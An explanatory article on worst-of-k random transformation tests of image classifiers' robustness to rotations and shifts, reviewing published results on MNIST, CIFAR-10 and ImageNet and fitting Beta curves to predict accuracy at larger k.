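# Worst-of-k random transformation tests of model robustness

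## What a worst-of-k test measures

A worst-of-k test measures how accurate a machine-learning model remains when its inputs change slightly. The tester draws k random changes for each input, such as slight rotations of a photograph, runs the model on all k altered copies, and counts the input as correct only if the model gets every copy right. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran the test with k = 10 on image classifiers, using small rotations and shifts. The result lies between accuracy under one random change, which takes little compute to measure but often overstates robustness, and accuracy under the worst possible change, which usually can't be measured.

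An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list ("cat", "truck" and so on). A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's prediction. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the correct label. The loss is a finer measure of how badly the model did on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training minimizes the average loss rather than the error count because the loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, while the error count changes in jumps and has no slope between them for a gradient method to follow.

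### Average change and worst change

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. A transformation set contains the allowed changes to an input, none of which should change its correct label. Random accuracy is the model's accuracy when each image receives one random transformation from the set. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation in the set.

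These can lie very far apart. Take two imaginary models. Model A fails on 5% of the transformations of every image. Model B fails on all the transformations of one image in twenty and on none for the rest. Both have a random accuracy of 95%, and a tester who tries one transformation per image cannot tell them apart. Under the worst transformation A gets every single image wrong, while B still gets 95% right. (Ten draws per image already separate them: B stays at 95% and A drops to about 60%.)

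The failure probability p(x) is the chance that the model misclassifies a random transformation of the image x. Random accuracy is one minus the average of p(x) over the images, so it doesn't depend on how failures are spread among them. Worst-case accuracy depends only on how many images have at least one transformation that causes a misclassification, however rare that transformation is.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. They point out that a few hundred or thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. Whether a rare failure matters depends on how the system is used. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial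 Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, consider settings where even one catastrophic error is unacceptable. A low average error offers little reassurance in those settings, because the system could still behave arbitrarily badly on any given input.

### Rotating and shifting an image

Rotations and shifts are the standard example because three numbers describe them completely: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image as the point (0, 0), the transformation moves the pixel at (u, v) to

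u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The image first turns about its centre and then slides. With θ = 30°, δu = 3 and δv = 0, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to roughly (11.7, 5.0). Because that is not a whole-number position, the software computes the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Turning and sliding also leave empty corners and edges, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black.

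Their transformation set allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on images 28 or 32 pixels wide. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, added shears and changes of scale, which raised the number of parameters from three to six.

### The procedure

1. Fix the transformation set and a probability distribution over it, normally the uniform one.
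2. For a test image, draw k settings of (δu, δv, θ), each independently of the others.
3. Apply each setting to the original image, which gives k altered copies. (The changes do not pile up on one another.)
4. Run the model on every copy.
5. Keep the worst result. If the model gets any copy wrong, the image counts as wrong.
6. Do the same for every test image, with fresh draws. The share of images that count as right is the worst-of-k accuracy.

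With k = 1, the test measures random accuracy. As k rises, Engstrom and colleagues write, it "interpolates between a random choice and grid search". Grid search tries every point of a fixed grid over the transformation set, and grid accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right at all of those points. Their grid had five values for each shift direction and 31 for the angle, which makes 775 transformations per image. That is feasible with three parameters, but each further parameter multiplies the count. Six parameters with only ten values each would require a million runs of the model per image.

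The tests, in order of how thoroughly they search, are one random draw, the worst of k draws, the grid, and the true worst case over infinitely many settings. The grid's place in this order depends on how many settings each test tries, and no theorem guarantees it. A random draw can land on a harmful angle between two grid points, and with k in the thousands, the random test may well find more failures than a grid of 775 settings.

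Researchers can also set a robustness standard directly between the average and worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance ρ and count an image as failed when its failure probability exceeds ρ. The worst-of-k test has a similar but less sharp threshold. With ten draws, an image that fails on half of its transformations almost never passes, while one that fails on a thousandth of them passes about 99% of the time.

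### Why the result is an upper bound

The bound follows from the fact that the k draws are themselves members of the transformation set. Write c(x, t) = 1 if the model classifies image x correctly after transformation t, and 0 if it does not. For any draws t₁, …, t_k from the set S,

min over t₁, …, t_k of c(x, t) ≥ min over all t in S of c(x, t)

because the smallest value in a part of a collection cannot be below the smallest value in the whole. Averaging the left side over the test images gives the measured worst-of-k accuracy, and averaging the right side gives the worst-case accuracy on the same images. Averaging again over the random draws, and over random test images, keeps the inequality. In expectation, therefore, worst-of-k accuracy is never below worst-case accuracy. On a fixed set of images the bound holds for every single run as well, lucky or unlucky.

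The same argument applies to the grid and to any other search that stays inside the set. Uesato and colleagues make the general point that the loss measured against any particular adversary, meaning a procedure that searches for harmful inputs, is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of what the tester wants to know. Here the error always makes the model look better than it is, and you can't tell from the measured loss how large the error is. It can be large. For one published defence against tiny pixel changes on the CIFAR-10 image set, accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% when they replaced the original attack with a stronger one.

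The worst-of-k adversary is weak in that ten draws may miss a failure that exists, although any failure it finds is real.

How much a worst-of-k test misses depends partly on how little information it uses. It needs only the model's outputs, so anyone who can submit images and read the answers can run it. The tester can choose all k settings in advance, because the result on one copy doesn't affect the settings for the next. Barbany Mayor's alternative, an evolution strategy, uses earlier results to draw new settings around the worst one found so far. A first-order attack uses still more information. It increases the loss step by step by following its gradient with respect to the angle and the shifts, which requires full access to the model's internals. More information doesn't guarantee a better search, since a gradient can lead to a minor local peak, and on rotations and shifts ten random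 draws do better than a first-order attack.

Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive" in another sense, for an attack designed against the particular defence under test, and they consider evaluations without such an attack to be of very limited use. A worst-of-k test is non-adaptive in this sense too.

As k grows without limit, the draws eventually hit every harmful region that has positive probability. Robey, Chamon and colleagues call this limit by its measure-theory name, the essential supremum, and note that it is still a weaker adversary than the true supremum because it excludes harmful settings whose total probability is zero. This distinction hardly matters for rotations and shifts. The model's scores change continuously with the angle and the shifts, so a clear misclassification at one setting extends to nearby settings. In practice, though, such a region may be too small to hit reliably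 with a feasible number of draws.

### Choices that change the number

"Worst" can mean two things, which can give different results. Selection by loss keeps the copy with the highest loss and checks whether the model classified it correctly. Selection by error counts the image as wrong if the model misclassified any copy. Suppose there are five classes and k = 2. On the first copy, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.24 and each of the other four 0.19, so its prediction is correct but very uncertain, and the loss is 1.43. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.45, one wrong class 0.52 and the other three 0.01 each, so its prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. Selection by loss keeps the first copy and counts the image as right, while selection by error counts it as wrong.

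Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, use an example of this kind to show that even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an error. This cannot happen with two classes, because the correct class has a probability below one half when the prediction is wrong and above one half when it is right. With K classes, a correct prediction needs a probability only a little over 1/K, so its loss can be anything up to ln K, while a wrong prediction can have a loss as low as ln 2, or 0.69. The search can miss an error only when the highest loss falls between those values. The upper end of this range grows with the number of classes, from 2.3 for ten classes to 6.9 for a thousand.

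Selecting the copy with the highest loss, rather than a misclassified copy whenever there is one, can only raise the measured accuracy. This makes a weak adversary slightly weaker, and there is no good reason to accept that in a test. Barbany Mayor explicitly ranks any misclassification above any correct answer and uses the loss only to break ties. Robey, Pappas and colleagues get the same result by selecting the copy with the largest margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the model errs, so this method selects a misclassified copy whenever there is one.

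Random augmentation trains the model on one random transformation of each example per step. Worst-of-k training instead tries k random transformations of each example and trains on the one with the highest loss. An invariance penalty is an added training loss that increases when the model's outputs for an input and its transformed copy differ.

A tester must also decide how to treat images that the model misclassifies before any change. The set of rotations and shifts includes leaving the image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Random draws almost never include the unchanged image. The model may therefore classify all k copies correctly even if it misclassifies the original, and for some models random accuracy is slightly higher than clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original correctly for a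 changed copy to count as an adversarial example, and that some count any copy that changes the model's prediction.

That last version counts changed predictions instead of errors. The corresponding average measure is consistency, the probability that a random transformation leaves the model's prediction unchanged, whether or not it was correct. Measuring consistency requires no labels, but a model that classifies a cat as a dog at every angle is perfectly consistent on that image.

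An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A model gets 900 of 1,000 unmodified images right, and 600 of those stay right on all k copies. Of the 100 it gets wrong, 10 are right on all k copies, and 30 keep the same wrong answer on every copy.

| Scoring rule | Images that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All k copies right | 610 of 1,000 | 61.0% |
| All k copies and the original right | 600 of 1,000 | 60.0% |
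| All k copies right, counting only images right at first | 600 of 900 | 66.7% |
| Prediction the same on the original and all k copies | 630 of 1,000 | 63.0% |

Every row uses the same model and the same random draws. The gaps between rows come from the 100 images that the model misclassified before any transformation, so the gaps shrink as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

### The assumption about labels

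The test is meaningful only if the original label is still correct for the transformed image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) state this assumption formally in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They group together all the versions of an image that small transformations connect, and assume that once the group is known, knowing the specific version adds no information about the label. A handwritten 6 violates this assumption if the set of transformations includes half-turns, because the rotated digit looks like a 9. Rotation limits such as 30° are meant to prevent this.

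Violations can lower worst-of-k accuracy more than average accuracy. If one transformation in fifty pushes the object out of the frame, average accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. But ten random draws include such a transformation about 18% of the time, and the test then counts the image as wrong. Engstrom and colleagues checked for this by padding the images with a black border before transforming them, so that no part of the picture could be lost, and accuracy still fell steeply.

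Test images may already be tilted, so a photograph with a tilt of 20° can end up at 50° after an allowed rotation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far an observed image has already been transformed, so they search a fixed range around it, which may include versions that do not occur in practice. Including those versions can make the test harsher, while the small number of draws makes it more lenient. Worst-of-k accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the tester's chosen set of transformations, which may differ from the changes a model will meet in use.

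## Rotations and shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two years before the first worst-of-k experiments, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far an image must be transformed to change a classifier's answer. For each image, they looked for the smallest combination of rotation, shift and change of scale that did so, then averaged these distances over many images. A high average meant that the model tolerated large transformations.

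To define "nearest", Fawzi and Frossard transformed the image gradually, added up the small pixel changes along the way, and used the length of the shortest such path, divided by the overall intensity of the image. This let them measure rotations and shifts on one scale, though there is no obvious way to convert degrees to pixels. Directly comparing the original and transformed images pixel by pixel works less well, because once a thin object has moved clear of its old position, the difference is the same whether the object slid a little or turned and travelled a long way. Their search started from the unmodified image and tried a grid of settings, nearest first, until the model's answer changed.

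On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, two classifiers had almost the same test error (0.7% and 0.8%) but clearly different scores for shifts (1.7 and 2.1). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, adding a third layer to a network cut its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its score strongly. But for images with an average score or lower, a person could hardly see the difference between the original and the copy that fooled the three-layer network. Training on randomly transformed digits raised the score of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, by about 50%, putting it ahead of a convolutional network trained without such copies.

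The computation this search requires grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, and the networks tested with it were small. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the outward search with gradient steps that move an image towards the point where the model's prediction changes, while keeping it a transformed version of the original. This made it feasible to test networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Small and sometimes imperceptible transformations changed these networks' predictions too.

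The distance to the nearest failure doesn't determine the probability of failure, since a failure close to the original may be very rare. To measure how often random changes cause failures and how many more a thorough search finds, one has to run both tests on the same model over the same range of allowed changes.

### The setup

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a short workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, made a first comparison of this kind, on MNIST alone. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.17% on clean images to 81.88% under one random rotation and shift, and to 63.78% under a first-order attack. On a fine grid of 4,900 settings per image, with 1-pixel steps and 100 angles, it fell to 0.01%, meaning that nearly every test digit had at least one setting at which the network misclassified it.

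The full study, which first appeared in 2017 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, added CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the worst-of-10 test. Engstrom and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks, then a standard design for image classification, for the other two. As before, rotations were limited to 30° and shifts to 3 pixels, or 24 pixels on the larger ImageNet images. If the 775 grid settings are evenly spaced, neighbouring angles are 2° apart, and neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images but 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. The ImageNet grid can easily miss a failure that depends on a shift of a few pixels, so grid accuracy is probably a looser upper bound there than on the other two datasets.

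The first-order attack took 200 steps, following a gradient calculated with the method from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). With bilinear interpolation, pixel values vary continuously with the sampling position, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the three parameters. Where the set of nearest pixels changes, the slope jumps and the derivative is undefined, so the method uses a sub-gradient instead. After each step, the attack resets any parameter outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. The full search requires 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the network, while the worst-of-10 test requires ten forward passes.

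Each dataset had a "standard" model, trained in the usual way, and one trained with random augmentation over the same range of rotations and shifts as the tests.

| Model | Clean | Random | Worst-of-10 | First-order | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.33% | 98.78% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
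| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 90.92% | 79.92% | 85.92% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 68.60% | 50.62% | 66.05% | 32.90% |

### What the standard models lose

The standard CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies about 93% of unmodified images and 61% of images after one random transformation. It classifies all ten randomly transformed copies correctly for only 20% of images, and every transformation in the grid for 3%. The ten transformations are chosen at random, without regard to the model, yet they lower accuracy by more than 70 points. Engstrom and colleagues therefore consider spatial robustness a practical concern even without an attacker. A failure found within ten random tries can also occur when someone holds a camera at a slight angle.

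The standard MNIST model's grid accuracy is 26.02% here, compared with 0.01% in the workshop paper. The coarser grid may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because random accuracy, which doesn't depend on the grid, was also higher (94.23% against 81.88%). The networks or the method of transforming the images must also have differed.

Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. Under the grid search, the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 66.17% with shifts alone and 24.71% with rotations alone. On MNIST the two figures were 89.80% and 70.98%. Shifts alone therefore caused errors on about 10% of the MNIST digits and rotations alone on about 29%, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. Combining shifts and rotations caused errors on 74%. At least a third of the digits thus survived every tested rotation and every tested shift but failed under some combination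 of the two, and testing each kind of change separately would miss these failures.

Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet included random crops, which are routinely used to improve clean accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also trained models without them. On ImageNet, removing the crops lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, to 70.81%, and cut grid accuracy nearly in half, from 31.42% to 16.52%.

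### A model that looks robust on average

The augmented CIFAR-10 model has 90.02% accuracy on clean images and 90.92% with one random transformation per image. Its accuracy drops to 79.92% under the worst of ten random transformations and to 58.90% under the worst transformation on the grid. Someone who tested only one transformation per image would therefore wrongly conclude that random augmentation had solved the problem.

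The model fails on about 9% of randomly transformed images, but about 41% of the test images have at least one grid setting that makes it fail. The failures are spread thinly over many images, much as they were for the imaginary Model A.

Random augmentation still helps. It raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.02% to 95.79% on MNIST, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But random accuracy, the figure most people would look at, reaches its ceiling long before grid accuracy does. Training over a wider range than the tests used, up to 40° and 4 pixels, added only about 3 more points of grid accuracy on CIFAR-10.

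The ImageNet results are the discouraging ones. Augmentation raised random accuracy by 5 points and grid accuracy by only 1.5, but lowered clean accuracy by 10. The augmented model is also more accurate on randomly transformed photographs than on unmodified ones (68.60% against 65.96%), presumably because few of its training images were upright and centred.

The worst-of-10 test revealed much more of the models' weakness than one random draw, but how much more depended on the model. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the worst of ten draws captured 70% of the drop from random to grid accuracy. It captured about a third of the drop on the augmented CIFAR-10 model, about half on the two ImageNet models, and about 30% on the two MNIST models. No fixed correction can therefore convert worst-of-10 accuracy into grid accuracy. Raising ImageNet grid accuracy substantially required a different kind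 of training, on the worst of ten random draws.

The worst-of-10 test ranked models more reliably than it estimated their grid accuracy. For each dataset, it put all the standard and augmented models, with and without crops, in the same order as the grid. The exception in the wider comparison was a CIFAR-10 model trained against small pixel changes, which scored just below the standard model on the worst-of-10 test (19.38% against 20.13%) but just above it on the grid (6.02% against 2.80%).

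### Why ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps

In every row of the table, ten random draws found more failures than the first-order attack did, using a fraction of the computation and no access to the network's internals. On ImageNet, the first-order attack left the augmented model with 66.05% accuracy, marginally above its clean accuracy, and reduced the standard model's accuracy about as much as one random draw did. Yang and colleagues later confirmed in their own comparison that grid search finds more harmful rotations and shifts than first-order attacks do.

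The attack can also mislead a tester about which of two models is more robust. An MNIST network trained against small pixel changes had 81.23% accuracy under the attack, slightly higher than the standard network's 79.84%. Under grid search, the pixel-trained network had only 1.20% accuracy, while the standard network had 26.02%. Taking the worst of ten random transformations ranked them in the same order as grid search, with 51.18% for the pixel-trained network and 73.32% for the standard one.

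*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls it hardness inversion when a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who has the gradients can ignore them and draw at random, so the model's true accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than against random draws. If the measured accuracy is higher, the evaluation is incomplete, often because the search got stuck at a local optimum.

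Gradient search appears to miss errors here mainly because it gets stuck on low peaks in the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images from each dataset as a surface over rotation angle and left-right shift. Most of the surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs whichever peak it starts on. If the model is a little less confident but still correct at the top, the search has found no error, and more steps won't help. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search almost no direction.

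For each of 50 random photographs, a second set of plots showed which rotation angles made the ImageNet network misclassify it. These angles fell in scattered intervals rather than in one block at the far ends of the range, so the network could be wrong at one angle, right a few degrees further on, and then wrong again.

An invented example shows why this favours random draws. Suppose a network misclassifies an image in three separate bands of angles, which together cover 12° of the 60° range. One random angle falls in a band with probability 0.2, and at least one of ten does so with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose the loss has eight peaks of equal width, and only three are at misclassified angles. One climb from a random start ends at an error with probability 3/8, or about 38%, whether it takes 20 steps or 200. At least one of ten independent climbs would end at an error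 about 99% of the time.

In the workshop paper, Engstrom and colleagues describe a single gradient climb from randomly chosen parameters, which limits how far their result generalizes. Their experiments show that one long climb is a poor use of a budget in this setting, but not that gradients are worthless. A tester who drew ten settings and climbed a little from each might well do better than with ten draws alone. Kanbak and colleagues, whose method also follows gradients, added momentum and an adjustable step size because in their experience these made it less likely to settle in a local minimum.

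First-order attacks work well on small changes to individual pixels, the usual subject of robustness research, and earlier researchers had found that they consistently reach high-loss points there. They probably do worse on rotations and shifts because there are fewer dimensions to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and a search gets stuck only where no combination of small changes to them raises the loss. With only three parameters, a search is much more likely to reach a point where every direction lowers the loss. Engstrom and colleagues give low dimension as the likely reason that the bumps are such an obstacle, but they did not test this separately, and in the workshop paper they explicitly present it as a conjecture. Low dimension also helps the random test, since ten points cover a three-parameter range far better than they could cover thousands of pixel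 values.

The way software resamples a rotated image may make gradient-based search harder. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, point out that the gradient of bilinear interpolation depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels in the original image, which may have little to do with the effect of turning the whole image by several degrees. They sampled extra points around each pixel and fitted a linear approximation to them. In an image-alignment task, the resulting gradients let the search find the right answer from further away. The problem was worst when the transformation also shrank the image heavily, which rotations and shifts do not do, and Jiang and colleagues did not test their method on searches for harmful transformations. Interpolation also cannot be the whole explanation, because the plots by Engstrom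 and colleagues show low peaks in the loss itself, which would remain even if the gradient were perfect.

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the first-order attack left accuracy at 62.69%, so it was slightly weaker than a single random draw, which left 60.93%. This is odd because a search that starts from a random setting and keeps the most harmful point it finds cannot, on average, do worse than its starting point. Perhaps this search started close to the unmodified image, where the model is most reliable, or kept the final point instead of the best one. It may also have moved from a misclassified point to a correctly classified one with a higher loss, which can happen when there are more than two classes.

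### The black-canvas control

If a rotation or shift pushes the object out of the frame, the network's mistake is weak evidence of poor robustness. To test whether this explains the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained new models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with the black border described earlier, which keeps the whole picture in view, and repeated the tests.

| Model on padded images | Clean | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid | Grid without padding |
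|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.81% | 70.23% | 25.51% | 6.55% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 91.45% | 90.82% | 80.53% | 63.64% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, standard | 73.60% | 46.59% | 29.51% | 15.38% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 64.60% | 67.75% | 47.32% | 28.51% | 32.90% |

Cropping was not the main cause of the drop, because padding did not remove most of it. On CIFAR-10, padding recovered 4 or 5 points of grid accuracy, out of a loss of 90 points for the standard model and 31 for the augmented one. On ImageNet, the padded models did worse than the unpadded ones, and padding halved the standard model's grid accuracy.

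Shifts account for much of the ImageNet result. Under shifts alone, the standard model's accuracy was 60.42% without padding and 28.03% with it, even though shifting an image on a black canvas moves the picture without cutting any of it off. One possible reason is that the model nearly always saw the black frame in the same place during training and came to rely on its position. Padding prevented cropping but also changed how the images looked, so the difference between the last two columns does not isolate the effect of cropping.

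The control therefore rules out lost content as the main explanation, but it doesn't show how much the black areas themselves contribute. Every rotated image in the study, padded or not, has tilted black edges that ordinary photographs lack. Models trained with black fill lost accuracy when the gaps in the test images were filled with mirrored pixels instead.

### What the study leaves unsettled

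The networks are now old, and many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested eighteen ImageNet classifiers, including several vision transformers, against rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. Their search divides the range of transformation settings into boxes, runs the model at the centre of each box, and subdivides the boxes most likely to contain a failure.

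All eighteen models lost accuracy. A typical vision transformer fell from 81.40% to 41.20%, and the best model, a large transformer named BEiT, fell from 85.60% to 65.60%. The worst, a 34-layer residual network, fell from 64.40% to 10.60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, but the tendency is loose. A 50-layer residual network with 26 million parameters scored 54.00% under the test, higher than the typical transformer with 86 million. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the limits differ and scaling is included. They do show that the weakness Engstrom and colleagues found is also present in newer architectures.

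Wang and colleagues also computed a lower figure for each model, the share of images for which their method indicated that no failure existed. For the 50-layer network it was 31.12%, so for almost a quarter of the images they had neither found a failure nor ruled one out. The lower figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how steeply the model's scores can change, which they estimated from the settings already tried.

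More recent work has reported similar weaknesses in other tests. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared several vision transformers under worst-case shifts, and the most robust was one designed to limit the effect of sub-pixel movement. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that vision-language models, which take both images and text, often fail to recognise that one character is a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 was among the models tested. Comparing rotated characters is a different task from naming an object in a tilted photograph, so this result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

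Engstrom and colleagues used one set of limits for all their tests, and the size of the accuracy drop must depend on those limits. In the workshop paper, they combined rotations and shifts with small pixel changes to test a network trained with random augmentation, and recorded which settings a grid search chose. Most were at the extremes of the range. A 15° limit would presumably have produced a smaller drop, but results for one range can't show how much smaller. They also can't show whether ten random draws would still find a similar share of the failures if the set included scaling and shearing. The one comparison that Wang and colleagues made between random picks and a grid suggests that random search becomes less effective relative to a grid as parameters are added. On a 50-layer residual network, both methods reduced accuracy to 58% with rotation alone. With shifts and scaling added,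 random picks reduced it to 49% and the grid to 46%. The random search used many picks, so the gap could be wider with only ten.

Engstrom and colleagues also hardly varied the number of draws. They report accuracy for k = 1, k = 10 and the grid of 775 settings. For the augmented CIFAR-10 model, these accuracies are 90.92%, 79.92% and 58.90%. They report nothing between ten draws and the grid, so it is unclear whether accuracy levels off soon after ten or keeps falling through the hundreds.

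## How accuracy falls as k grows

How far accuracy falls beyond ten draws depends on how unevenly the failures are spread over the images, and a short formula relates the two. Researchers use the same formula for language models that get many attempts at a task, so much of their recent work on large k also applies here.

### The formula

If an image x has failure probability p(x), the model gets one random copy right with probability 1 − p(x). Because the draws are independent, it gets all k copies right with probability (1 − p(x))^k. Averaging over the images gives the expected worst-of-k accuracy:

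A(k) = average over x of (1 − p(x))^k

This holds for selection by error. Selection by loss gives the same result or a slightly higher one.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on tasks such as customer service, introduced the same quantity under the name pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older and more common measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If finding a misclassified copy counts as a success, A(k) is one minus pass@k. Independence between attempts is an assumption for an AI agent, but the tester's random number generator guarantees it for an ordinary image classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

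The imaginary Models A and B both have a random accuracy of 95%, but the formula gives them very different curves. Model A fails on 5% of the transformations of every image, so its accuracy is 0.95^k, which falls to 0.6% at k = 100. Model B fails on every transformation of 5% of the images and on none of the others, so its accuracy is 95% for every k.

Every other model with 95% random accuracy has a curve between these two. The curve can't rise above the flat line, because (1 − p)^k is never more than 1 − p. It can't drop below 0.95^k, because the average of (1 − p)^k is at least the k-th power of the average of 1 − p (Jensen's inequality). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this inequality to detect when an AI agent's attempts do not all share one success probability. In that case, the measured pass^k is far above the k-th power of the average success rate.

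### Robust and fragile images

The standard CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 60.93% under a single random transformation. Its worst-of-10 accuracy would be about 0.7% (0.6093¹⁰) if every image were equally likely to fail, and 60.93% if each image either always failed or never did. The measured value was 20.13%, so images must differ a lot in how easily they fail, but some must fail under only some transformations.

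Engstrom and colleagues took each image that a model classified correctly before any change and measured the share of grid settings at which the model got it wrong. Most images were misclassified at only a small share of the settings, but a substantial minority were misclassified at 20% or more. On MNIST, with rotations and shifts combined, about 10% of the digits reached that 20% level.

An image that fails on 2% of transformations survives ten random draws 82% of the time, while one that fails on 20% survives only 11%. Yang and colleagues show an image of the robust kind, which their standard model classified correctly at most rotations on their grid but misclassified as an airplane at one. If an image failed at only one angle in thirty, ten random angles would include a failing one just 29% of the time.

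The same differences explain why the curve flattens. The first few draws eliminate most of the fragile images, so the remaining images are more robust on average than the original set, although no individual image becomes harder to break. Each further draw therefore eliminates a smaller share of the remaining images.

### Predicting 775 draws from ten

To predict accuracy at larger k, one needs the whole distribution of p(x) over the images. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many images near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1. If both are below 1, the density is U-shaped, with most images at one extreme or the other. For this family, the average in the formula becomes a simple product:

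A(k) = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

Each factor is the share of the remaining images that survive the next draw. Two measured accuracies are enough to find the two unknowns, α and β. Random accuracy gives the first factor, and worst-of-10 accuracy gives the product of the first ten. For the standard CIFAR-10 model, this gives α ≈ 0.62 and β ≈ 0.96. The first draw eliminates 39% of the images, the second 24% of those left, and the tenth only 6% of those left.

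The predictions below come from a new fit to the accuracies that Engstrom and colleagues published for k = 1 and k = 10. They are shown beside the accuracy measured in that study on a grid of 775 settings.

| Model | α | Predicted, k = 100 | Predicted, k = 775 | Measured, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.22 | 47% | 30% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 0.005 | 97% | 96% | 95.79% |
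| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.62 | 5% | 1.4% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.06 | 70% | 62% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.11 | 37% | 29% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 0.13 | 38% | 29% | 32.90% |

All six predictions are within four percentage points of the grid results, although they use data from at most ten draws. They also suggest that the augmented CIFAR-10 model's accuracy keeps falling slowly after ten draws, to about 70% at a hundred.

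The fitted shapes are plausible too. For the standard ImageNet model, the curve is strongly U-shaped. The model misclassifies about half of the photographs under less than 10% of transformations, and about 24% under more than 90%. It also misclassifies 24% of the unmodified photographs, presumably mostly the same ones. In the fit for the standard MNIST model, 9% of the digits have a failure probability above one fifth, which is close to the 10% in the plot, assuming that the plot describes this model.

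The fit was less accurate for the two networks trained against small pixel changes. It predicted 7% on MNIST, where the grid gave 1.20%, and 1.6% on CIFAR-10, where the grid gave 6.02%. A Beta curve through two points is therefore a good rough guide for ordinary and augmented models, but it can be off by five or six percentage points.

### Why a grid is not 775 random draws

Some of the remaining error comes from the comparison itself, since the grid differs from 775 random draws in several ways.

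About two thirds of the grid's 775 settings have at least one parameter at a limit of its range, because two of the five values for each shift and two of the 31 angles are limits. A uniform random draw almost never lands exactly on a limit. Failures are more common near the limits, so the grid is a harsher test than 775 random draws.

The evenly spaced grid also leaves no large gaps in the range, while random draws cluster and can leave some. If a failure region covers 1/775 of the range, 775 random draws miss it about 37% of the time. The grid will usually hit such a region if the region is about as wide as the grid spacing in every direction.

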